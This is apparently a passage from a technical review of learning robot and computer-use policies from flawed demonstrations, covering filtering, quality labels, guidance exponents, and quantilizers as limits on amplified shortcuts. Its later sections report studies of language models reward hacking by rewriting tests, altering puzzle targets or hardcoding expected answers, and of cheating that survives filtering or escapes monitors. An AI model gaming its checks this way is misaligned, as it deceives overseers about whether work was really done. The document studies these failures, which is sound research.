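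The missed grasp and retry in the cup recording would be particularly difficult for GiB. It relies on a fixed number of subtasks, and on the real robot it finds their boundaries from cues such as the gripper opening. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that retrying a step can put the boundaries in the wrong places.

### Strategies that fail when the robot copies them

Demo-SCORE trains a classifier on a robot's own runs to identify which demonstrations the robot can copy. Chen and colleagues also tried using this classifier to drop individual chunks instead of whole demonstrations.

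They tested both versions on a simulated task with a square nut and peg. The data mixed recordings from a skilled person with successful attempts by programs that gripped the nut differently. The figures are averages over six such mixtures:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Cloning all demonstrations | 79.9% |
| Return conditioning on demonstrations and robot runs | 87.1% |
| Adding the robot's successful runs to the demonstrations | 88.2% |
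| Demo-SCORE, dropping chunks | 93.4% |
| Demo-SCORE, dropping whole demonstrations | 94.4% |

The classifier can overfit to runs from one version of the policy, so Chen and colleagues choose among several classifiers by testing them on runs from a later version. Without this check, the success rate fell to 88.5%.

The demonstrations contained no artificially added errors. On a real robot, Demo-SCORE tended to drop demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side.

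Filtering by the classifier's scores might remove the wrong part of the cup recording. A robot that has knocked over a cup will usually fail unless it has learned to recover, so the classifier would give low scores to states with a fallen cup, including steps 41–60, in which the operator correctly sets the cup upright. The start of the bad grip, when the cup is still standing, could score higher.

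### Inferring the intended action

Counter-BC, the method that Sagheb and Losey use to recover what a teacher meant, does not look for bad segments at all. It lets the policy replace each recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the demonstrations more consistent. The designer sets a radius Δ, and C(s,a) is the set of actions within that distance of the recorded action. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_(s,a) Σ_(a′ in C(s,a)) π̂_θ(a′|s) × log π_θ(a′|s),

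where π̂_θ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses one action inside the set, whether or not it is the recorded one.

Suppose three operators in the same state aim at points −1, 0 and 1 cm from the cup's centre. With a radius of 1.5 cm, any point between −0.5 and 0.5 cm is close enough to all three, so the policy can settle there. If a fourth operator grips the edge at 5 cm, no point is within 1.5 cm of all four. Widening the radius to 5 cm would make any point from 0 to 4 cm acceptable, including some bad grips. The method is therefore better suited to correcting imprecise actions than wrong choices.

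Experiments support this. In one simulation, where an artificial teacher usually gave the best action but sometimes added random noise, an older method that favours the most common actions occasionally beat Counter-BC. Counter-BC generally did better with other kinds of noise and with recordings from real people.

Sagheb and Losey also had 20 people teleoperate a robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes each. The players sometimes accidentally missed the puck or hit it off-centre. In 50 tests per method, policies trained on 200 to 3,200 recorded actions hit the puck significantly more often with Counter-BC than with plain cloning or either of two other methods. Counter-BC with a radius of zero is the same as plain cloning, and a radius that is much too large can make the policy worse than that. Without outcome labels, the designer has to run the robot to find out which radius works.

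### Wrong steps in recorded computer work

Computer recordings divide naturally into steps such as clicks, scrolls and typed text. This makes it easy to leave a single wrong step out of the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t × log π_θ(a_t | history, screen),

where m_t is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. The wrong step can stay in the history. If someone opens the wrong menu at step 7 and closes it at step 8, the model learns to close a wrong menu but not to open one.

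*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applies this idea to 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers. They were not asked for flawless demonstrations, so the mistakes are natural. The tasks average 18.6 steps, or about 420,000 steps in total, which would take a long time to check by hand. Instead, a vision-language model checks each action by comparing the screenshots before and after it. Training ignores any step that the model marks as wrong or redundant. The model also writes reasoning for the correct steps, which can mention an earlier error and how to fix it.

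The largest OpenCUA model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer work. An early model trained on screens and actions alone completed 4.4% on OSWorld. The final version also included written reasoning and other changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding wrong steps.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) filters a mixture of human-collected and automatically labelled recordings. A model repeatedly predicts each recorded action, and the filter drops steps where less than 30% of the predictions match. A further check drops clicks that fall outside their intended part of the screen. This leaves 81,000 steps from 9,000 trajectories. A mismatch may reveal a mistake, but it can also mean that the person took a correct action the model would not have predicted.

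Other work grades the steps of AI agents' attempts rather than people's. *WebSTAR* (2025) uses a separate grading model because final success is weak evidence that any one step was correct. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) removes wrong steps from both successful and failed attempts, and keeps the earlier history as context. These methods could work on human recordings, but people make different mistakes from agents, so the graders would need to be tested again on human data.

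Graders that see the whole attempt also judge each step with hindsight. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) gives its grader the full record and trains only on steps that the grader rates as reasonable, partly to exclude exploratory steps that the agent later corrects. But a person who opens two wrong menus before finding the right one may have had no way to know where to look. If training excludes both guesses, the model gets no examples of how to search.

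## Labelling quality for the policy instead of discarding data

Once someone has found the fumble in steps 31–40 of the cup recording, quality conditioning keeps those steps in the training data and labels them as bad instead of discarding them. The policy receives the label as an extra input during training and learns which actions go with which label. When the robot runs, the input is always "good". Return conditioning works in much the same way, but its success label is the same for a whole attempt, while a quality label can change from one second to the next. The fumble can therefore be labelled bad, and the reach before it and the recovery after it good.

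### The formula and its exponent

The resulting policy is

π_w(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × [μ(a|s, good) / μ(a|s)]^w,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, use this formula to connect image-generation techniques with reinforcement learning, and Amin and colleagues base their robot-training method on it. Here μ(a|s) is a clone of the whole log, and μ(a|s, good) is a clone of only the actions with a good label. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(good|s,a) / P(good|s). It is above 1 for actions that get the good label more often than average.

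The exponent w sets how strongly the policy follows the label. At w = 0 the policy ignores it, at w = 1 it imitates the actions labelled good, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between those actions and the rest. Suppose that the label in the original cup log is simply the success of the attempt. The ratio is then Q/V, which is 1.15 for the firm grip and 0.64 for the edge grip:

| w | Share of firm grips | Robot's success rate |
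|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 89.1% |

Brun and Sun's formula gives these same shares for success conditioning after one, two and five rounds. Raising the exponent needs only the original log, not fresh attempts by the robot. This shortcut is exact here because the task has a single decision. In a longer task, new rounds would also update the value of early actions as later behaviour improves, which a larger exponent does not do.

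Frans and colleagues prove that the policy is at least as good as the demonstrators whenever the chance of a good label never falls as the advantage rises. To prove this for a single state, let f(A) be that chance raised to the power w. The new policy's average advantage is E[A × f(A)] / E[f(A)], with both averages taken over the demonstrators' actions. Because f(A) never falls as A rises, E[A × f(A)] is at least E[A] × E[f(A)], which is zero because the demonstrators' average advantage is zero. The proof assumes true advantages, but in practice only estimates are available.

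With a hard threshold on the true advantage, any exponent w above 0 should give the same result. Every firm grip in the cup log would get a good label and every edge grip a bad one, so the policy would choose firm grips 100% of the time. Frans and colleagues used such a threshold and note this, but they found that changing w still improved results, probably because a trained network learns only a blurred version of the threshold.

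### One network for both policies

The formula needs a policy with the label and one without it. A single network can supply both if training hides the label at random, which Frans and colleagues did for 10% of examples. Their policies use flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion models that generate images. Such a policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action over several small steps. At each step, the network outputs a direction, v, in which to change the numbers. The robot follows

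v = v(no label) + w × [v(good) − v(no label)].

Adding directions in this way corresponds to multiplying probabilities, because each direction reflects the gradient of a log-probability. With this technique, called classifier-free guidance, a designer can try several values of w on one trained network, whereas changing the temperature in advantage weighting requires retraining.

Frans and colleagues compared guidance with advantage weighting on eight sets of human recordings from robomimic, using the same critic for both. Guidance averaged 56% success and weighting 46%. One reason, they suggest, is that weighting lets a few examples dominate each training batch, while conditioning uses every example equally.

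The results do not show that either method beats plain cloning. On the nut-and-rod task, guidance reached 50.0% with the proficient operator's recordings and 16.7% with those of all six operators. Plain cloning reached 78.7% and 52.7% in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But all of these recordings succeeded, so a critic has little to base its labels on.

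Guidance can also work without a critic. Frans and colleagues trained policies on simulated tasks, labelling each action with a state reached later in the same attempt. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased success from 13% to 37% on a cube-moving task with camera images, and from 4% to 30% in a very large maze. On several of the hardest puzzles, success stayed near zero at both settings.

### RECAP: turning a success mark into a text label

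Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, a method for training a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands.

1. People mark each episode as a success or a failure, which gives the time-based reward described earlier (−1 per step, plus a large penalty for failure).
2. A value network learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction. It gives a probability to each of 201 bins, and V is the average over the bins.
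3. The estimated advantage of an action is the reward collected over the next 50 steps (one second), plus V at the end of that second, minus V at the start.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative".
5. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from this input. Training hides the label 30% of the time.
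6. When the robot runs, the input always includes "Advantage: positive", and the robot no longer needs the value network.

Suppose the value network predicts that a task will take another 200 steps. If it predicts 150 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 150 + 200 = 0. If the robot works quickly and the prediction falls to 120, the advantage is +30. If the robot fumbles and the prediction is still 190, the advantage is −40.

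The threshold determines what counts as negative. Amin and colleagues set it so that about 30% of the human demonstrations counted as positive in the first stage of training, and later about 40% of the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they counted only about 10% as positive, because training on good demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow. RECAP therefore labels a lot of competent work negative, and the label means "not among the best" more often than "mistake". Amin and colleagues rely mainly on this threshold rather than the exponent, because strong guidance can produce overly aggressive motions. When they use guidance, they set w between 1.5 and 2.5.

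The first stage uses tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many robots and tasks. To save computing time, it estimates the advantage from the return over the rest of the episode instead of over the next second. An edge grip that happened to hold could then get a positive label, just as it passes a success filter. Amin and colleagues report that this noisier estimate worked well on such a large and varied dataset.

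In the second stage, the policy trains on demonstrations of the one task it will perform, and every step gets a positive label. Amin and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than using the estimated labels, but it also treats any mistakes in the demonstrations as good actions. The robot then practises, people mark the outcomes, and both networks train again on the enlarged dataset.

### Why corrections always count as positive

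During practice, an expert may watch the robot and take over to prevent or repair a mistake. RECAP labels the expert's actions positive, whatever the value network estimates. The robot's own actions in the same episode keep the labels based on the network's estimates, so the error that made the expert step in can still be labelled negative.

Amin and colleagues compare this to DAgger, a 2011 method in which the robot acts and an expert shows what it should have done. DAgger treats corrections as expert behaviour, and RECAP does the same so that the policy will imitate them. The choice makes sense if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best action or consistent quality, and that taking over mid-task is disruptive. Corrections also do little for finer points such as speed. They are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing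 the robot solutions it would not find by itself.

The rule also protects careful rescues that estimated labels could wrongly mark as negative. RECAP's reward favours speed, so an operator who slowly sets a cup upright might fall below the threshold despite doing the right thing. But the rule also gives a positive label to an operator who takes over and then mistakenly catches the cup by its edge. In the HABC tests, the critic's average weights for corrections stayed close to 1, so labelling every correction positive would probably have changed little there.

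### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

RECAP's practice rounds more than doubled successes per hour on two tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90% on all tasks except varied laundry.

To compare ways of using the advantages, Amin and colleagues trained two other policies on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. One used advantage weighting, and the other used a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-advantage actions more likely while limiting each change to the policy. Both achieved far fewer successes per hour than RECAP and showed little if any improvement over the policy that had collected the first practice data. Advantage weighting had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each change.

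The data slightly favoured the two alternatives, since RECAP's own improved policies had collected some of it. But the advantage-weighted policy started from a model trained without advantage labels, whereas RECAP had used them from the beginning, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the difference between labelling and weighting. Amin and colleagues did not compare RECAP with plain filtering by the same labels.

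A separate test shows that RECAP can remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a flat starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can fix a robot's repeated error when the success label counts that error as a failure, but little evidence that it can find occasional slips in a log of human work.

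Amin and colleagues also trained a policy for T-shirts and shorts on only the human demonstrations and corrections, and it did worse than the policy whose training data included the robot's attempts.

### π0.7: speed, quality and mistakes in the prompt

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a later paper from the same company, replace the single advantage label with three pieces of information:

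| Label | In training | When the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, to the nearest 500 steps | 15th percentile of the task's episode lengths |
| Quality | Score from 1 to 5 for the episode | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the segment contains a mistake | False |

People assign the quality scores and mark mistakes, such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask. The labels go into the prompt as text, for example "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Training omits all three labels from 15% of examples, and each one separately from another 5%, so guidance is possible here too. Ai and colleagues write the guidance formula differently, so their settings of 1.3 to 2.2 correspond to w between 2.3 and 3.2.

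Several labels together can describe the cup recording accurately. The fumble would have "mistake: true" and the recovery "mistake: false", but speed and quality describe the whole recording, which is slow and perhaps worth a 3. If no fast recording with a score of 5 includes a knocked-over cup, the robot's run-time prompt contains a combination of labels that has no examples of recovery. The policy then has to transfer what it learned about recovery from slower recordings. Hiding some labels during training may help, but the published tests don't isolate the effect.

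The labels let Ai and colleagues train on data that many teams would throw away, including failed demonstrations and the attempts of earlier robot policies, some from RECAP's specialist policies, each trained for one task. Without further training, π0.7 was competitive with these specialists on all their tasks, and it completed more box and varied-laundry tasks per hour. Removing either the three labels or the earlier policies' attempts from training made π0.7 worse on every task, especially in successes per hour.

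A controlled test on folding T-shirts and shorts is more relevant to human logs. Ai and colleagues had the operators' recordings rated for fold quality and speed, then made four training sets from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of them. On each set, they trained one model with the three labels and one without. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse.

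An unlabelled model trained on the best 30% is filtered BC, so this test also compares filtering with labelling. Recordings that a filter should remove became useful once they had labels. But the test covered only one task, and its labels came from people who had watched the work. The method may not do as well with labels estimated by a network, or with far fewer recordings.

### ALIGN: a label the policy can ignore

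Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested conditioning on much smaller datasets. One robot had to stack three bowls in order, and another had to hang a key on a hook. For each task, operators recorded 100 standard demonstrations and 100 with one or two deliberate retries. All 200 ended in success.

ALIGN gets its labels from the order of frames. It trains a classifier on pairs of frames from 400 separate standard recordings without retries. The classifier learns to label a pair positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. It then labels each frame of the policy's training data by comparing it with the frame 50 earlier. The label is positive if the task appears to have progressed enough between the two.

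Wang and colleagues compared ALIGN's labels with those from two other methods. One follows RECAP and applies a threshold to changes in a value estimate. The other follows χ0, a 2026 method that predicts an advantage within each stage of a task. To check the labels, annotators marked the start of each retry or failure in 250 further recordings. The 20 frames after the start of a retry and the 30 after the start of a failure counted as bad, and the rest as good. Precision is the share of positive labels that were correct, and recall is the share of good frames that got a positive label.

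| Labels | Bowls: precision | Bowls: recall | Key: precision | Key: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP-style | 98.1% | 71.1% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| χ0-style | 97.8% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 75.6% |
| ALIGN | 97.7% | 79.2% | 90.7% | 89.1% |

ALIGN wrongly labels fewer good frames negative. The RECAP-style rule labels the lowest-ranked 30% of frames negative, so it must mislabel many good frames if mistakes are much rarer than that. ALIGN has no fixed share, and it labelled only 4.0% to 5.7% of the training frames negative. High precision is easy when most frames are good, and neither measure gives the share of bad frames that a method caught.

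The labels made a large difference to the robots, and so did the way they entered the policy:

| Training | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations, no labels | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| All demonstrations, no labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| χ0-style labels as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN labels as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN labels in the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

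Each figure comes from 30 runs. For the bowls, the gap between ALIGN and the χ0-style policy is too large to be chance, but for the key (17 successes against 10) it could be chance.

The last two rows use the same labels. A text label first passes through the large part of the network that processes images and language, and has to influence the actions from there. Wang and colleagues found that switching the text from "positive" to "negative" had only a weak effect on the actions. Their measure keeps the image and the random starting numbers fixed, changes only the label, and records how the network's output moves:

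separability = B / (B + W)

B is the variation between the two labels' average effects, and W is the variation in each label's effect across tests. The score is near 0 if the policy ignores the label or reacts to it inconsistently. ALIGN therefore feeds the label directly into the part of the network that generates actions, where it rescales the signals at every layer. Among six ways of supplying the label, those with higher separability tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.95 for the bowls and 0.93 for the key).

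If 95% of the frames are labelled positive and the image alone usually predicts the action, ignoring the label barely raises the training loss, so the policy may learn to ignore it. The result is then close to a plain clone of all the data, including the mistakes. Guidance can amplify a weak label effect, but if the label has no effect, the ratio in the formula is 1 and raising it to any power changes nothing.

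When the labels had three classes instead of two, success fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for the bowls and from 56.7% to 33.3% for the key. The extra class only divided the same frame-order signal more finely, so this result is not evidence against π0.7's 1-to-5 scores, which people assign.

### Conditioning against filtering with the same labels

As with return conditioning, unlimited data would make conditioning at w = 1 the same as filtering. Any difference has to come from limited data, from the exponent or from the way the network learns. Wang and colleagues made the direct comparison on a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door. Each policy had 50 runs:

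| Training | Success | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations, no labels | 28% | 50.2 s |
| With retries added, no labels | 34% | 51.7 s |
| RECAP-style labels, conditioning | 64% | 42.5 s |
| ALIGN labels, filtering | 76% | 50.5 s |
| ALIGN labels, conditioning | 86% | 43.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from identifying the bad frames. Deleting them, 5.7% of the total, raised success from 34% to 76%. Keeping them with a negative label raised it to 86%, but that is 43 successes instead of 38, a difference that could easily be chance. Filtering with ALIGN's labels also did better than conditioning on the RECAP-style ones, by a margin that could also be chance. Conditioning may have made the robot faster, since both conditioned policies took seven to eight seconds less than the filtered one when they succeeded.

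Bad data can teach the network skills that good and bad attempts share, as in return conditioning. The network can also learn from it what to avoid, which guidance can then use. A policy cloned from only the good actions never learns this. Both benefits should grow with the amount of data that a filter would remove. In the wardrobe test, a filter would have removed one frame in 18, so there was little to gain. In the laundry test, 70% of the recordings fell outside the best group, and the labels made them useful.

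Unlike conditioning, filtering doesn't depend on the policy learning to use a quality label. It is also easier to check, because the designer can inspect the remaining data. For a small log with few mistakes, deleting the bad segments is a sensible first step, and conditioning is worth using only if it does better in tests.

Labels are never perfect, and the exponent changes how much their errors matter. Suppose that the label in the cup log should be good for every firm grip and bad for every edge grip, but is wrong at random for a certain share of each. The policy then grips firmly this often:

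| Wrong labels | w = 1 (same as filtering) | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 60.9% | 50.9% | 40.9% |

A larger exponent can make up for random label errors as long as labels are right more often than wrong, but it makes the policy worse when most labels are wrong. Conditioning also keeps firm grips that were wrongly labelled bad, which a filter would delete along with what they show about reaching and lifting. But random errors weaken the connection between label and action, which makes it easier for the policy to ignore the label.

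Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. If a progress model scores every recovery as a setback, a filter deletes the recoveries, while conditioning keeps them but labels them "bad". Because the robot always runs with the "good" label, the recoveries then help it no more than if they had been deleted. Raising the exponent would steer it further away from setting the cup upright.

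## High scores reached in ways the demonstrators did not intend

A policy that imitates lucky attempts gets lower scores than the attempts it copied. A policy can also reach the high score every time, but in a way that nobody wanted. This can happen by three routes:

- The outcome label rewards something that the designers do not want.
- Selection turns a rare shortcut into a common one.
- The user asks for a score that nobody achieved, and the policy combines behaviours that no demonstrator combined.

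### A shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred

Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts to put a cup on a shelf. In 990 of them, the operator places the cup by hand and succeeds 594 times (60%). In the other 10, the operator throws the cup and it lands on the shelf. A camera checks only whether the cup is on the shelf, so all 10 throws count as successes, and they are also the fastest attempts. Throws made on purpose are not demonstrator mistakes, but the designers still don't want them, because a thrown cup may crack or hit someone.

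How often the robot throws depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Share of throws |
|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 1% |
| Cloning the 604 successes | 1.7% |
| Cloning the fastest 100 successes | 10% |
| Cloning the fastest 10 successes | 100% |
| Guidance by the success label, w = 5 | 11.5% |
| Guidance by the success label, w = 10 | 62.6% |
| Advantage weighting with true advantages, β = 0.1 | 35.5% |
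| Advantage weighting with true advantages, β = 0.05 | 96.8% |

Filtering by success does little harm here, but keeping only the fastest 1% of attempts leaves only throws. Accurate advantages correct for luck, but they make this problem worse because every throw succeeds by the camera's standard, so a good critic gives throws a high weight. With β = 0.05, the robot's measured success rate would be 98.7%, and the designers could not detect the problem from that number.

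A result by Russo explains the gap between filtering and weighting. It concerns an action that demonstrators choose with a small probability δ, when the new policy must stay within a fixed distance of theirs. Success conditioning measures that distance with the chi-squared divergence, which lets the action's probability rise only to the order of √δ. Advantage weighting is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which lets it rise to the order of 1/log(1/δ). For an action that people take once in 10,000 attempts, these limits are about 1% and 11%, ignoring constant factors.

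### What the label leaves out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what the designers want into two parts:

U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

U is the explicit reward, which is used in training. I is the implicit reward, which covers everything the designers care about but left out of U. For a thrown cup, U is 1 and I is negative because of the damage. A label is a proxy if I is not always zero, which is probably true of most labels.

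Carey's best-known example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise the score went round in a small circle collecting a boost and never finished the race. The program was trained without demonstrations, so the score alone caused this behaviour.

The direct remedy is a label that covers more of what people want. In the robot tests by Amin and colleagues, people judged box assembly by whether the robot finished, whether the box was undamaged and whether the stack was stable. But a designer can add a criterion only after thinking of the problem, and few people would think to specify that a robot shelving cups must not throw them.

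### Solutions that passed their tests by cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an outcome filter lets shortcuts through, using AI models rather than people as demonstrators. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the test. It can solve the puzzle honestly by filling in a correct expression, or cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or changing the puzzle to an easier one.

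This gives two outcome labels. The proxy label records whether the test in the model's own files passes. The true label, which was never used in training, records whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or just under 190, were cheats. Discarding so few attempts could have raised the share of cheats by only about 3% of its earlier value, so nearly all the increase in cheating came later.

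They first trained smaller models to imitate the kept solutions. Right after this supervised stage, the models almost never cheated. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test. For two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts during training and was over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to cheat from the same reinforcement learning without the supervised stage.

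Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after imitating the cheats, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. Two of the eight models tested learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of these, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini's cheats, overwrote the test. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but the recorded cheats may have taught a particular trick as well as a general tendency to cheat.

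A separate experiment held the training set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were cheats. Three small models began cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Two of them also had a lower final cheating rate at 5%, while the third ended near 80% at all three shares.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after all the training. On these problems the model cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers straight into its code.

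When the cheats were removed before the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-7B went through the same reinforcement learning with almost no cheating and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. Instructing the model not to tamper with the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter version of the instruction brought honest solutions down to zero.

Shortcuts in human logs are worrying because they may become common only after testing. A clone that throws 1% of its cups may never throw one in a short test. If the robot then practises with the same label, as many of the systems described earlier do, it can already throw cups, and the label rewards every throw. Under the formula for repeated success conditioning, the share of throws in the cup log would pass 50% in the ninth round. This experiment can't show whether people's shortcuts spread as readily as o4-mini's.

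### When accurate filtering is not enough

Countdown-Code suggests that an accurate filter solves the problem. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a case in which it does not. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. The procedure, as Azarbal and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

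1. Generate solutions with an instruction that encourages the model to pass the tests by any means.
2. Remove every solution that cheats.
3. Train the model on the remaining solutions, with the encouraging instruction deleted.

With the instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time. Another model judged each solution to filter out the cheats, and Azarbal then searched the final set of 146 examples by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed, so every remaining answer was honest. Even so, the trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the instruction stayed in place during training.

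The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. It mentioned the tests in half of the kept examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered writing code to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct program anyway. Training on such examples teaches the model to think about cheating, and it may then cheat on a new problem.

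However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two newer models that already cheated a lot, cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than when the instruction stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They had not tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible.

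The closest human equivalent is a log from operators whose manager told them to shelve cups as fast as possible, even by throwing them. Deleting the throws would leave 990 placements that look careful, but some would include a hurried windup that ends in an ordinary grip, and a robot might learn the windup. This is a guess, since most recordings of people contain no written reasoning, but it is a reason to store the operators' instructions with the log.

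Both experiments depend on someone being able to recognise cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a monitor systematically misses some cheating, filtering out or penalising only what it flags does not stop a model from learning to cheat.

### Rewards for speed and strong guidance

A reward based on time, like that of Amin and colleagues, uses time as a proxy for skill and sets how much reliability can be traded for speed. If a failure carries the same penalty as 1,000 steps, saving 60 steps offsets up to 6 percentage points of extra failure risk. There is no penalty for anything the annotators do not count as a failure, such as a dented box, a splash of coffee or a motion that makes bystanders step back.

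Amin and colleagues attribute the aggressive motions mentioned earlier to strong guidance rather than to the time penalty. A high exponent can push the policy towards the extremes of the demonstrated range of actions, because the policy eventually favours the action most strongly associated with the "good" label, however rare it was. If faster movements get that label more often, that action will be among the fastest demonstrated.

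A time reward favors fast episodes, and a larger guidance exponent pushes the policy further towards that extreme, so the two can reinforce each other. Keeping guidance weak limits this effect, and so does asking for a quick episode instead of the quickest on record, as π0.7 does.

### Quantilizers: a limit on amplification

Even if nobody can list all the harmful shortcuts in advance, a designer can limit how much selection amplifies them. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which is based on this idea, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximises profit might cause one. A quantilizer instead takes possible actions from a trusted source, such as people's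 behaviour, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Let D(a) be the probability that the demonstrators take action a. A quantilizer spreads all its probability over a fraction q of theirs, so for every action

P(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let c(a) be any harm that the action does, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

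Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the demonstrators' own. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing among the demonstrated actions gets a higher expected score under the same limit on harm.

Filtered BC is close to a quantilizer that selects whole attempts instead of actions. Keeping a fraction q of the attempts can multiply the share of throws by at most 1/q. In the throwing example, keeping the 604 successes means q = 0.604, and the share of throws grew by a factor of 1/q = 1.66. Keeping the fastest 1% means 1/q = 100, and the share grew from 1% to 100%. Both cases reach the limit because the filter kept every throw.

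Carey turns this into a guarantee about what the designers want. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages no worse than −k in the demonstrations, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. If a thrown cup does as much damage as two successful placements are worth, then k = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The average loss per attempt is then at most 0.03 when keeping the successes, 0.2 when keeping the fastest 10%, and 2 when keeping the fastest 1%, which is more than a successful placement can earn.

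### Where the limit stops protecting

The limit is a multiple of the harm demonstrators already do, so it helps only if that harm is small. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures in the reward, but should not leave out ones the teacher often commits. That seems reasonable for throwing cups, but less convincing for habits people no longer notice, such as clicking through a security warning. A very severe harm can also be unacceptable at any multiple. If one recorded attempt in 1,000 would injure someone, even doubling that rate is too much.

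Filtered BC can also exceed the limit, because a policy chooses its actions separately in each situation. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cups are easy to reach, and operators shelve all of them by hand. The other 100 are hard to reach. Operators try to place 99 of these and fail every time, and they throw the last one onto the shelf. The filter keeps 901 attempts, so 1/q is only 1.11. But the only success with a hard cup is a throw, so a policy that fits the filtered data perfectly throws every hard cup. This raises the share of cups thrown from 0.1% in the log to 10%, so the harm grows a hundredfold.

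The limit still holds within each starting position, and for the hard cups 1/q is 100. But a designer who looks only at the overall fraction would miss this. Such cases may be common, because people are most tempted by shortcuts when the proper way isn't working. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini also cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

Decisions in sequence cause a related problem. Choosing from the top half of actions at each of 10 steps can make one particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms at each step, it at most doubles, but a harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow 1,024-fold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps by assuming that the harms at each step are independent. Deleting a backup and then formatting the disk, for example, breaks this assumption.

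Several methods in the table of throws have no limit of this kind. Success labels with w = 10 raised throwing by a factor of 63, although 60.4% of the attempts were labeled good. Each new round of practice and filtering multiplies the limit again.

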